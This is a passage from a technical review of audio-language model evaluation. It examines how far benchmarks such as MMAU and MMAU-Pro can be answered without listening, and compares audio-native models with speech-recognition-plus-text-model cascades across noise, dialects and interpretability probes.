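Foo and colleagues also tested whether the questions require the whole recording. They cut each clip into two, three, four or five equal parts and ran the model on each part separately. On average, no single part led to the right answer for 4.2% of the questions that needed audio on MMAU, 3.0% on MMAR and 4.0% on MMAU-Pro. They concluded that nearly 96% of the questions that needed audio can be answered from a fragment.

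Under this rule, one right answer from any fragment is enough. A model that guesses independently among four options on each of five fragments will be right at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$$

so about three-quarters of the questions that really do need the whole clip would pass as solvable from a part of it. With two fragments the figure is 44%. The paper does not state how many fragments the classification used, and it makes no allowance for guessing.

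If there were five fragments and the guesses were independent, the published 3.0–4.2% would correspond to a true share of about 13–18%. With two fragments, it would be about 5–8%. Real guesses are probably less independent, because a model that gets nothing useful from any fragment still receives the same question each time and may well repeat the same wrong answer. Luck would then make less difference. The true share is therefore probably higher than the published one, but these figures aren't enough to determine by how much.

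Another of the paper's measures averages accuracy over the fragments instead of looking for one success, so lucky guesses don't accumulate. Accuracy on MMAU's speech questions was 39.5% with no audio, an average of 57.5% with half of the clip, and 67.2% with the whole clip. Half the clip therefore gave 65% of the gain from the whole clip. If a question needs both halves, neither half should help much by itself, so such questions can account for at most about 35% of the gain. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 18% for MMAU's environmental sounds and 7% for its music.

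These ceilings are loose, but they support a milder version of the original finding. Most of the questions depend on something local, such as a single word, a bark or the timbre of an instrument. This is unsurprising, since MMAU clips average ten seconds, and it is a fair thing to test. But it makes a high MMAU score weak evidence that a model can follow a long conversation.

### Whether harder questions remove the shortcuts

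Kumar and colleagues designed MMAU-Pro partly to stop models from answering without listening. To check, they gave five text-only language models the questions and answer options with no audio, transcript or caption. The models scored 29–40% on MMAU and 28–41% on MMSU. The researchers summarize the MMAU-Pro scores as 16–30%, though their results table goes up to 32.9%. They concluded that language cues alone cannot solve MMAU-Pro.

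In an audit by Foo and colleagues, the text model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 41.0% on the multiple-choice questions without the recordings, 15 percentage points above chance. Qwen3-Omni, the audio-native model built on it, scored 59.5% with the recordings. The text model's margin above chance was 45% of Qwen3-Omni's.

The two groups also disagree about models they both tested, so part of the disagreement comes from how they ran and scored the models.

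| Text-only model on MMAU-Pro | Kumar and colleagues | Foo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.9% | 20.3% |

The differences run in opposite directions, so neither group's method consistently gives higher scores. Kumar and colleagues turn a model's reply into a vector and choose the option whose vector is most similar. Foo and colleagues extract the chosen option with a program, and use Claude 4.5 Haiku to read any reply that the program can't interpret. The lowest score, 16.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is well below the 23.4% that Kumar and colleagues give for random choice. This points to a problem with the replies or the scoring, because a model with no useful cues would score at about chance. The score is therefore weaker evidence that MMAU-Pro resists shortcuts than it first appears.

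Kumar and colleagues also replaced the recordings with random noise. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, a clear sign that it had been using the sound. Audio Flamingo 3 fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%, and Phi-4-Multimodal from 38.7% to 34.9%. They take the drops as evidence that the questions contain few cues that a model could exploit without listening. That interpretation fits Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but is hard to reconcile with the result for Audio Flamingo 3, which kept 84% of its above-chance performance when given noise.

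Kumar and colleagues also tested whether more options make a question harder. On 177 questions, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 51.4% with three options and 37.8% with ten, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B went from 43.5% to 38.9%. They read this as a sign that larger sets of options push models to rely on the audio. But the score expected from guessing also falls, from 33.3% to 10%. After correction for guessing, Audio Flamingo 3 scores 27% with three options and 31% with ten, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B goes from 15% to 32%. The extra options are useful because they reduce lucky guesses, but there is no sign that they made the models listen more.

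Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. When Kumar and colleagues had language models rephrase the questions but kept the same recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score rose from 43.4% to 48.6% and Phi-4-Multimodal's from 37.5% to 41.3%. This supports their decision to have people write the questions.

The parts of MMAU-Pro differ greatly in how much they depend on audio. In the audit, recordings added 25 points on speech questions but only 2.9 points on questions about environmental sound. On the free-answer questions, the eight models scored slightly higher without the audio (67.9%) than with it (66.0%). A small language model grades those answers and is told to judge relevance, completeness and clarity as well as correctness, so a fluent but invented answer may get much of the credit. The 87 spoken-instruction questions depended most on audio. Scores on them fell from 52.6% to 15.7%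 without it, because a model that never receives the instruction can follow it only by chance.

### What a sound evaluation reports

Foo and colleagues recommend that developers publish scores with and without audio. Developers should also report the chance level alongside these scores, and use the same prompt and scoring for both runs. The score of a strong, recent text-only model is also useful, because the text prior grows as language models improve. A test that was hard to guess in 2025 may be easier to guess in 2026, even with the same questions.

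Deleting every question that a text model answers correctly is an imperfect way to remove questions that don't require listening. With four options, the model will guess correctly on about a quarter of the questions that can't be answered from the text, so these are deleted too. A newer text model may well solve some of those that remain. Shuffling the options and repeating the run several times would more reliably separate real cues in the text from lucky guesses.

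An evaluation also needs to state exactly how the researchers presented the questions to the model and scored its replies. The *SpectCount* (2026) researchers could not find official instructions for running MMAU, so they reconstructed prompts that roughly reproduced each model's published score. They also chose the final version of their own model by its performance on 9,000 MMAU questions, which tends to inflate its score on that test.

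Such choices can move a score by more than the gap between rival models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 65.2% on MMAU's test-mini in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), 71.5% in a table of published results in *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), and 74.8% in the audit by Foo and colleagues. Qwen3-Omni's instruction-tuned version scores 69.0% on MMSU in *WeMM-Video* and 77.8% in *Escape the Language Prior* (2026). MMSU has 5,000 questions, so a difference of almost nine points is too large to be due to chance. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that rows copied from other papers give context and are not controlled comparisons. Many other results tables mix sources without this warning.

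Researchers should count replies that contain no answer separately from wrong answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o-audio scored 55.4% on MMAR with a free-form prompt and 67.6% with a prompt that made it reason step by step. The share of replies with no answer fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning may come from the model replying in a form that the researchers could score.

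A single average also mixes questions about words with questions about sound. In the evolving-rubrics paper, OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 scored 82.2% on MMSU's perception questions about meaning and 29.1% on those about paralinguistic cues, such as emotion and other qualities of the voice. Its overall MMSU score of 63.4% describes neither ability. Even a separate score for the voice questions doesn't show whether the model used the voice, because the words may point to the same answer. Checking that requires comparing the model's answers to the original recording with its answers to an input that keeps only the words.

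*MuLA-Bench* (2026), a multilingual test on long recordings, separates questions with semantic evidence from questions with acoustic evidence in its main results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus nearly tied overall, at 61.3% and 60.9%. Gemini led by 72.1% to 66.8% on the semantic questions but scored only 26.6% on the acoustic questions, compared with 42.1% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

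## Audio-native models compared with speech recognition plus a text model

The gap between semantic and acoustic questions on MuLA-Bench suggests that a cascade would struggle mainly with questions about how somebody spoke. Anyone choosing between the two designs therefore needs to know how much information the transcript loses for a given task, and whether an audio-native model uses that information. Billa proposed a measure of that loss and, in February 2026, published a comparison that controls for the language model inside each system.

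### Acoustic surplus

Let $A$ be a recording, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer to a question about it. The acoustic surplus is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

The letter $I$ stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely answers has two. If the possible answers have probabilities $p(y)$, the uncertainty is

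$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

and $I(A;Y)$ is this uncertainty minus whatever remains once one has the recording, written $H(Y \mid A)$.

Suppose a traveller says "Well, that was quick" as a train pulls in, and half the people who say this on platforms are being sarcastic. The transcript then supplies zero bits about whether this traveller is being sarcastic. If tone of voice always makes this clear, the recording supplies one bit, so its surplus over the transcript is one bit. If even a perfect judge of tone could be only 90% sure, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the surplus would be 0.53 bits.

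Suppose the traveller says "The next train leaves from platform four", and the question is which of four platforms it leaves from. The recording and an accurate transcript both supply two bits, so the surplus is zero. If the recogniser left a gap in place of the number for one recording in twenty, and a listener could still make the number out, the transcript would supply 1.9 bits and the surplus would be 0.1. The surplus therefore depends on the recogniser as well as the question. A task is text-sufficient when the surplus is close to zero for the recogniser in use.

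The surplus $\Delta I_Y$ can't be negative if the transcript $T$ was computed from the recording $A$. Someone who has the recording learns nothing more about $Y$ from the transcript, since they could run the recogniser themselves, so $H(Y \mid A) = H(Y \mid A, T)$. Extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, so $H(Y \mid A, T) \le H(Y \mid T)$. Together these give $H(Y \mid A) \le H(Y \mid T)$, which is the same as $\Delta I_Y \ge 0$.

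The proof does not apply to a transcript that was not produced from the audio the model receives. When researchers add noise to a recording of a sentence that they have in writing, the written version may contain a word that nobody could recover from the noisy recording. Even an audio-native model that makes perfect use of the sound can then do worse than a language model that reads the correct text.

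A positive surplus also doesn't mean that a system benefits from it, because mutual information measures what an ideal listener could extract. Playing a recording backwards leaves its mutual information with the answer unchanged, since anyone can reverse it again, but most people would no longer understand a word. An audio-native model may similarly receive information about tone of voice that it can't use. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the speaker's gender could be read from the vectors that reached the language model, yet the system's answers were no better than guesses. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in general. Training on text teaches a language model which differences between inputs matter for the next word, and does little to make it respond to the others.

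### The step from equal information to equal answers

Billa's cascade equivalence hypothesis is that on text-sufficient tasks, where the transcript holds nearly everything relevant to the answer, an audio-native model and a speech recognizer feeding a text model should give the same response to each example, including the same wrong answers. The hypothesis assumes that the audio-native model recovers the transcript's content from the sound and that both systems use the same language model.

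The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. The first assumption is about information on the correct answer, which limits how well the best possible system could do but doesn't determine which mistakes an actual system makes. The two language models also receive different inputs, text embeddings in one system and audio vectors in the other, and audio training has often changed the language model's weights. Kumar and colleagues found that just rewording the questions on MMAU-Pro changed scores by several points, so identical answers from such different inputs would be surprising.

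The hypothesis is therefore best treated as something to test, and a failed prediction can have more than one explanation. If an audio-native model disagrees with its cascade on a task that can be solved from the transcript alone, it may have lost some reasoning ability during audio training, or an irrelevant feature such as the speaker's accent may have affected its answer.

The test should also have a matched backbone, meaning that the cascade uses the same language model that the audio-native model contains. Qwen2-Audio, for example, contains Qwen2-7B. Comparing it with Whisper plus the newer Qwen2.5-7B would mix the effect of direct audio with the effect of a better language model.

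### Four audio-native models and five cascades

Billa tested Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox v0.6, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 and 2025. Three cascades paired Whisper-large-v3 with the language-model backbones of the three open models. Two more paired Qwen2.5-7B with Whisper-large as a strong reference point and with the much smaller Whisper-small as a weak one. Billa compared Gemini with the strong cascade because Gemini's language model isn't available separately.

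Four of the six tasks were meant to be solvable from a transcript alone: trivia questions, news topics (AG News), sentiment (SST-2) and commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA). Synthetic voices read these aloud. The other two, emotion recognition on MELD and sarcasm detection on MUStARD, used clips from television.

| Task | Strong cascade | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
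|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Commonsense | 79.3% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 80.2% |
| Emotion | 51.8% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 30.2% | 51.9% |
| Sarcasm | 60.0% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 68.1% |

The strong cascade beat the open audio-native models almost everywhere, including on emotion, where direct access to the voice ought to help. On MELD, all three open models scored below the roughly 48% that a system would get by always answering "neutral". Gemini's lead on sarcasm is the only sizeable win for direct audio, but Gemini also uses a different language model, so the lead can't be credited to the audio.

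Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether two systems answer in the same way. For that, Billa used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the systems agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two systems label 100 remarks as sarcastic or sincere, and each calls half of them sarcastic. By chance they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If both instead call 90 of the 100 remarks sincere, chance agreement is 0.82, so agreeing on 82 gives a kappa of zero.

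Ultravox and a matched cascade with the same language model backbone agreed with a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. On commonsense questions, Ultravox trailed the strong cascade by almost nine points, and its kappa with that cascade was only 0.65. Its error rate there was statistically indistinguishable from the matched cascade's, so nearly all of the nine-point gap seems to come from the difference in language models.

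Qwen2-Audio's kappa with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 on sentiment to 0.85 on news topics. Two accurate systems often agree simply because both are right, so these figures should be compared with the kappa that unrelated systems would reach rather than with zero. Two unrelated systems with accuracies of 83% and 85% sorting news into four topics would reach a kappa of about 0.62, far below Ultravox's 0.93. For sentiment, using the strong cascade's accuracy as a stand-in for the matched one's, unrelated systems would reach about 0.50, so Qwen2-Audio's 0.54 shows hardly any shared behaviour beyond both systems being correct. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes sentiment differently from a cascade, though it evidently doesn't process it better.

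Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence that two systems work alike than shared right answers, because there are many more ways to be wrong. When Ultravox and its matched cascade both misjudged a news topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong ones. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the error arose in the language model. The two systems also made the same wrong choice in 85% of their joint errors on commonsense questions. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because unrelated systems can also make the same mistakes. For example, both systems filed a story about a Cisco and Microsoft partnership under business when the official label was science and technology, and plenty of unrelated systems would do the same. Matched pairs shared more errors than mismatched ones, which is better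 evidence that the backbone matters.

For Ultravox, the hypothesis holds well on news topics and fairly well on the other two tasks. For Qwen2-Audio, it largely fails on sentiment. Billa also investigated whether this is because Ultravox forms something like a transcript internally.

### Opposite results in noise

Billa then mixed babble, the sound of several people talking at once, into two of the synthetic voices. The noise level is the ratio of speech power to noise power, in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

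At 0 dB, the strong cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the text-sufficient tasks, while the audio-native models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini led the cascade by 2.0 points with clean recordings but trailed it by 5.6 at 0 dB. Billa attributes the cascade's smaller losses to the 680,000 hours of varied audio on which OpenAI trained Whisper, but this can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2-Audio's encoder also comes from Whisper. The cascade also keeps Whisper's decoder, which learned to choose plausible sequences of words, and this may help it handle noise.

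A test on spoken commands gave the opposite result. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Whisper-large-v3 plus Qwen2.5-Instruct, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The systems had to turn a request into a structured instruction for a device, such as an action and its object. The researchers fine-tuned every language model on the same written examples and no recordings. The two 7-billion-parameter systems performed almost identically when given the correct written command, so their differences on speech mostly reflect how they handle speech.

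On the Fluent Speech Commands test, the 7-billion-parameter audio-native model led the cascade by 1.0 point on clean speech, 5.0 points at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, and 5.6 points at 0 dB. In one example at 5 dB, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade produced a command to deactivate the feet. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly decreased the heat, probably by using its knowledge of smart-home commands to resolve an unclear first consonant, much as AudioChatLlama had recovered "GitHub".

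The same tendency also causes errors. When a speaker asked for "some rap music" at 5 dB, Whisper transcribed it correctly and the cascade chose rap, but Qwen2.5-Omni chose rock. On SLURP, a test of requests to a home assistant, also at 5 dB, the 7-billion-parameter audio-native model identified the type of request 8.8 points more often than its cascade. The smaller audio-native model matched its cascade on specific details such as names and genres.

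Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, found a similar advantage on 1,500 synthesised Korean questions about written passages. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B beat Whisper plus Qwen2.5-7B at every noise level. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, was 0.850 against 0.813 on clean speech and 0.630 against 0.518 at −10 dB. One wrong syllable can change a Korean question completely. In one of their examples, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the first dynasty. Telling the text model that its input might contain recognition errors didn't help, and it noticeably lowered one model's scores.

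Some of that lead is unrelated to how the models process audio. The cascade's language model, supposedly the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 0.819 when given the exact written question, less than Qwen2.5-Omni scored from audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's later training probably improved the language model itself. That improvement could account for most of the lead on clean speech, but only about a quarter of it at −10 dB.

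| Comparison | Task | Audio-native lead, clean | Audio-native lead, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sentiment | +2.0 | −5.6 |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Smart-home commands, public test | +1.0 | +5.6 |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Smart-home commands, company's own test | +0.5 | +10.5 |
| Jung and Choi, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Korean questions (F1 × 100) | +3.7 | +5.3 |

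### Chinese dialects and the choice of recogniser

*PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems on spoken reading comprehension in 110 languages and dialects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Many Chinese dialects have few recordings, so the team had a language model rewrite the text with dialect vocabulary and a speech synthesiser read it in the matching accent.

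| System | 10 major languages | 19 Chinese dialects | 81 less-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.9% | 78.6% | 40.2% |
| Whisper + Qwen2.5 | 83.7% | 62.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR + Qwen2.5 | 81.8% | 72.4% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3% | 83.5% | 84.6% |

The first three rows are close to a matched-backbone test. On dialects, the audio-native model led the Whisper cascade by 16 points. Replacing Whisper with Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser with much better coverage of Chinese, cut the lead to 6 points.

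Yang and colleagues argue that the audio-native models used intonation and stress that a transcript leaves out. Their test gives this little support, since they designed the questions in a neutral tone to isolate comprehension. A simpler explanation is that the recogniser got words wrong. Peng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified and Reproducible Experimentation Framework for Speech Understanding*, tested the two recognisers on KeSpeech, a collection of dialect recordings, and found character error rates of 30.7% for Whisper-large-v3 and 5.1% for Qwen3-ASR. If so, most of the acoustic surplus for dialect speech consists of ordinary words, and a better recogniser can shrink it.

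The remaining 6 points may be a real advantage for direct audio. Yang and colleagues ran speech recognisers on their synthetic speech and replaced or dropped clips with too many errors, which should have favoured the cascades if anything. But in the less-resourced languages, the Whisper cascade beat every open audio-native model. Gemini scored 84.6% there with direct audio input, so that input isn't the obstacle. The open models have probably had too little training in those languages.

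### Why the comparisons disagree

Recogniser quality can't explain why Billa got the opposite result from Choi and colleagues, because both studies used Whisper-large-v3 and added babble at the same nominal levels. But their tasks were very different. Billa's strong cascade lost at most 4.2 points at 0 dB, while the 7-billion-parameter cascade in Choi and colleagues' command study fell from 98.3% to 60.2%. A news story can still be recognised as sport after half a dozen words are garbled, but a command like "Heat down" has only two words.

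The audio-native models also differ in how well they resist noise. Both studies that favoured direct audio in noise used Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa didn't test. When Yang and colleagues added loud white noise to speech in the major languages, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 9.0 points, while Fun-Audio-Chat, another open model with almost the same score on clean audio, lost 19.1. Yang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Omni's training included more noisy speech. Whether audio-native models appear to resist noise better or worse than cascades therefore depends largely on which models are tested.

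Results can also depend on whether the speech is synthetic or human. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked the same 214 questions about the same 26 passages twice, once with a synthetic reading and once with a human one. The passages did not answer 126 of the questions, and the correct response to those was to say so. The cascade, made of Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-7B, wrongly answered 11.1% of them with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human readers. Qwen2-Audio wrongly answered 78.6% and 72.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions that did have answers, accuracy with human readers was lower by 22.7 percentage points for the cascade and 9.1 for Qwen2-Audio.

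Transcription errors, such as Whisper writing "Ontario" for "Monterey" and "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq", readily explain the loss of accuracy. They explain the invented answers less well, since a misspelt city doesn't make an unanswerable question look answerable. Still, only the recording changed, so the study is a reason for caution about any comparison that relies on synthetic speech. Billa's text-sufficient tasks use synthetic speech, which may have favoured the cascades. But synthetic speech doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Jung and Choi used a synthetic voice and found that the audio-native model performed better.

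### Spanish recordings and shared scoring rules

*ESCUCHA* has 1,000 questions about Spanish YouTube recordings, rather than synthetic speech, that last from 7 seconds to 85 minutes. A cascade of Whisper-large-v3 and the small text model Qwen3-4B answered 60.0% correctly. Five of the six audio-native models scored between 49.2% and 52.8%, and only Qwen3-Omni beat the cascade, with 74.4%. A trained human scored 90.1%. Qwen3-4B scored 41.0% without a recording or transcript, so the transcript added 19 points.

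About half of the questions require recognising particular words or phrases, which favours a transcript. Very long recordings also cause trouble for many audio-native models. The systems use different language models, so Qwen3-Omni's lead could come from its much larger one, but the cascade's lead over the others can't come from having a larger one. The cascade scored 63.9% on the 158 questions about people whose speech had been affected by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.7% on them and 56.1% on the other multiple-choice questions, so processing the audio directly did not prevent lower accuracy on unusual speech.

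Papers also score models differently, which makes their results hard to compare, so Peng and colleagues evaluated a cascade and several audio-native models with the same scoring programs. The cascade scored 76.5% on MMSU's reasoning questions, compared with 75.3% for Kimi-Audio and 89.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It did much worse than Kimi-Audio on tasks that depend on the voice itself. It recognised emotions with 52.6% accuracy, against 69.4% for Kimi-Audio, and identified the speaker's gender with 53.7% accuracy, about the same as guessing, against 92.0% for Kimi-Audio.

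The cascades were strongest on meetings, where a system must record who said what. In English, the error rate after matching each speaker to the right label was 17.3% for a chain of specialised models and 36.8% for a single end-to-end speech model. In Mandarin, the rates were close, at 41.9% and 43.7%.

*Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) describes an audio-native system and a cascade built for the same competition and trained on the same million examples. The audio-native system was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the cascade joined the Parakeet recogniser to Qwen2.5-7B. The organisers scored both on short clips and on recordings of up to 15 minutes.

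| Task | Audio-native, short | Cascade, short | Audio-native, long | Cascade, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER, lower is better) | 7.4% | 17.0% | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Translation (COMET, 0 to 1) | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.843 |
| Answering questions (BERTScore, 0 to 1) | 0.484 | 0.448 | 0.427 | 0.344 |
| Unannounced task (accuracy) | 0% | 72.2% | 0% | 72.2% |

On long recordings, the cascade did far better on tasks that depend on the exact words, but the audio-native model was better at answering questions, even though it transcribed the same recordings poorly. Evidently a model doesn't need to be able to transcribe every word of a talk to answer questions about it. The last row covers judging the quality of translations, a task the organisers revealed only at the competition. The audio-native system scored zero, while the cascade handled the task, perhaps because its language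 model had kept more of its general ability to follow written instructions.

### The same words with a different right answer

An audio-native model should outperform speech recognition plus a text model on tasks with an acoustic surplus, where the sound carries useful information that the words don't. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, built a test of such tasks called VoxParity. In nearly all of its 183 telephone scenarios, the caller's words stay fixed while the sound changes, and the correct action changes with it. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected. If a medical monitor is beeping in the background, the agent should put a hold on the disconnection instead of scheduling it.

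Mangla tested 28 audio-native systems in September 2026, including current models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and compared them with a cascade of Whisper-large-v3-turbo and the 120-billion-parameter text model gpt-oss-120b. The text model in the cascade receives only the transcript. On calls with an audible cue, the cascade scored 0.34 out of 1, equal to the median of the audio-native systems. The best audio-native system scored 0.57.

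Mangla also tested 23 of the systems on both the recording and the exact transcript. This works like a matched-backbone test, since the language model is the same in both runs. A system passed if switching from the transcript to the recording improved its actions by more than the same switch changed the cascade's. Eleven passed, including only one of the seven products built for live conversation. This is some progress over the models Billa tested, though it is uneven. Nearly all the test's scored calls use a single synthetic voice, so the results may differ with real callers.

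### Speed, cost, upgrades and inspection

Billa recommends cascades for text-sufficient tasks partly because they are faster and cheaper, but did not time them. Choi and colleagues timed both designs on the same graphics processor. The 7-billion-parameter audio-native model took 0.88 seconds per request, and its cascade took 1.11. A cascade has to run a recogniser's decoder before the language model can start on the answer. The two designs use similar amounts of memory. Qwen2-Audio has 8.2 billion parameters, and Whisper-large plus a 7-billion-parameter language model has 8.5 billion.

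The cost of a cascade depends heavily on its language model, which the builder can choose separately. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a tool for practising difficult workplace conversations. It compares Amazon's speech model Nova Sonic 2 with a cascade of Amazon's recogniser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a speech synthesiser. The two designs differed only marginally on three measures judged by language models, including the character's initial reaction. The smaller Claude Haiku was statistically equivalent to Sonnet on eight of nine measures of staying in character, so a builder could probably save money by using it.

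Engineers can also shorten a cascade's delay. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a phone assistant that uses the partial transcript to predict slow requests, such as searches, and start them before the user finishes talking. This cut the median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. An audio-native model produces no partial transcript, so it would need another way to predict requests early.

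Builders often combine the two designs. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compares two cascades with OpenAI's speech model GPT-Live. It plays all three the same recorded lines and measures them from outside. GPT-Live listens and speaks without a separate recogniser but hands tool calls to the same language model that the cascades use. For testing, Mangla counts a product as a cascade if it passes only a transcript to the model that chooses the action, whatever its makers call it.

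Cascades are easier to upgrade than audio-native models. When Yang and colleagues swapped Whisper for Qwen3-ASR in front of the same Qwen2.5 model, the dialect score rose by almost 10 points with no retraining. The swap also lowered the score on less-resourced languages by 4 points, so an operator with callers in many languages might want to keep both recognisers. Replacing the language model inside an audio-native model is harder, because the projector is trained to produce vectors for one particular language model. However, teaching either design a new task can be equally easy. Choi and colleagues adapted both using only written examples, and the audio-native models applied the new skill to speech.

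A transcript helps most when an engineer is inspecting an error. If the recogniser transcribes "heat" as "feet" and the text model gives an instruction to deactivate the feet, the engineer can read "Feet down" in the log, trace the error to the recogniser, and correct the text or add "heat" to a list of expected words. When Qwen2.5-Omni chose rock for a listener who had asked for rap, there was no intermediate text to check. An engineer could ask the model to transcribe the recording, but that would be a separate run with a different instruction, and the transcript might well contain "rap" even though the model had chosen rock.

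## Whether a transcript forms inside the model

When Qwen2.5-Omni chose rock instead of rap, its hidden states may have contained "rap", "rock", or nothing that corresponds to a word. Researchers have three main tools for examining these states, and the results of each are easy to overinterpret.

### Probes, the logit lens and LEACE

Researchers can also use linear probes, the weighted-sum predictors used to find pitch and speech sounds inside Gemma-4 12B, to look for letters. A probe is trained on thousands of hidden states from one layer, each labelled with the letter the speaker was pronouncing. It learns one weighted sum per letter and predicts the letter with the highest sum. If it does well on new recordings, the layer holds the letters in a simple form, but the model may not use them, just as the system built by Jin and colleagues failed to use the speaker's gender.

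A poor probe score proves little either, because a weighted sum can't extract everything a vector contains. Billa's control, a letter probe on Whisper, recovered only about a quarter of the characters even at the best layers, although Whisper transcribes clean speech with few errors.

The logit lens needs no training. Each layer of a Transformer adds something to a running vector, and only after the last layer does the model turn that vector into token probabilities. As *AudioLens* (2025) explains, a researcher can apply the final step early and see which tokens a half-finished vector already favours:

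$$p = \text{softmax}\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{Norm}(h)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, Norm is the model's final rescaling, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is its output matrix, with one row per token. If the vector for the middle of the platform recording gives "train" a high probability, the word comes from the model's own vocabulary, not from a classifier trained to find it. But the lens misses any information that doesn't line up with the output matrix. That matrix was also trained to predict the next token, so the lens may show the word the model expects instead of the one being spoken. Like a probe, the lens doesn't test whether the model uses the information it reveals.

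Concept erasure changes the hidden states and checks whether the answers change. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing a labelled property from a set of vectors while moving them as little as possible. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Suppose each vector has two numbers that vary independently. The average is (3, 1) for recordings that contain "train" and (1, 1) for an equal number that don't. The first number separates the classes, so LEACE sets it to the overall average, 2, in every vector and leaves the second alone. The general formula is

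$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors, $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions that go with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the first number were 0 in half of the "train" vectors and 4 in the other half, but always 2 in the vectors for other words, the averages would already match. LEACE would then change nothing, and a later nonlinear layer could still tell the classes apart.

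### Transcript words in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

Billa used all three tools on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, testing nine layers spread through each model with 1,000 recordings. The probe's score is the share of characters it recovers. For the lens, Billa took the most probable token at each position and counted how many of these tokens occur anywhere in the correct transcript.

| Layer | Ultravox, characters by probe | Ultravox, words by lens | Qwen2-Audio, characters by probe | Qwen2-Audio, words by lens |
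|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.0% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.1% | 49% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7% | 1.2% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 24 | 11% | 14.9% | 43% | 13.5% |
| 31 | 20% | 34.2% | 29% | 21.8% |

Words from the transcript become readable in both models from about layer 20. Ultravox reaches 34% at layer 31, and Qwen2-Audio peaks at 23% at layer 28, with fragments in several languages. One transcript contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", and the text decoded from Ultravox had the right place but the wrong date, "the House of Commons in July".

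The score ignores word order, so "the" and "of" count wherever they appear. The two columns of lens results also aren't quite comparable, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

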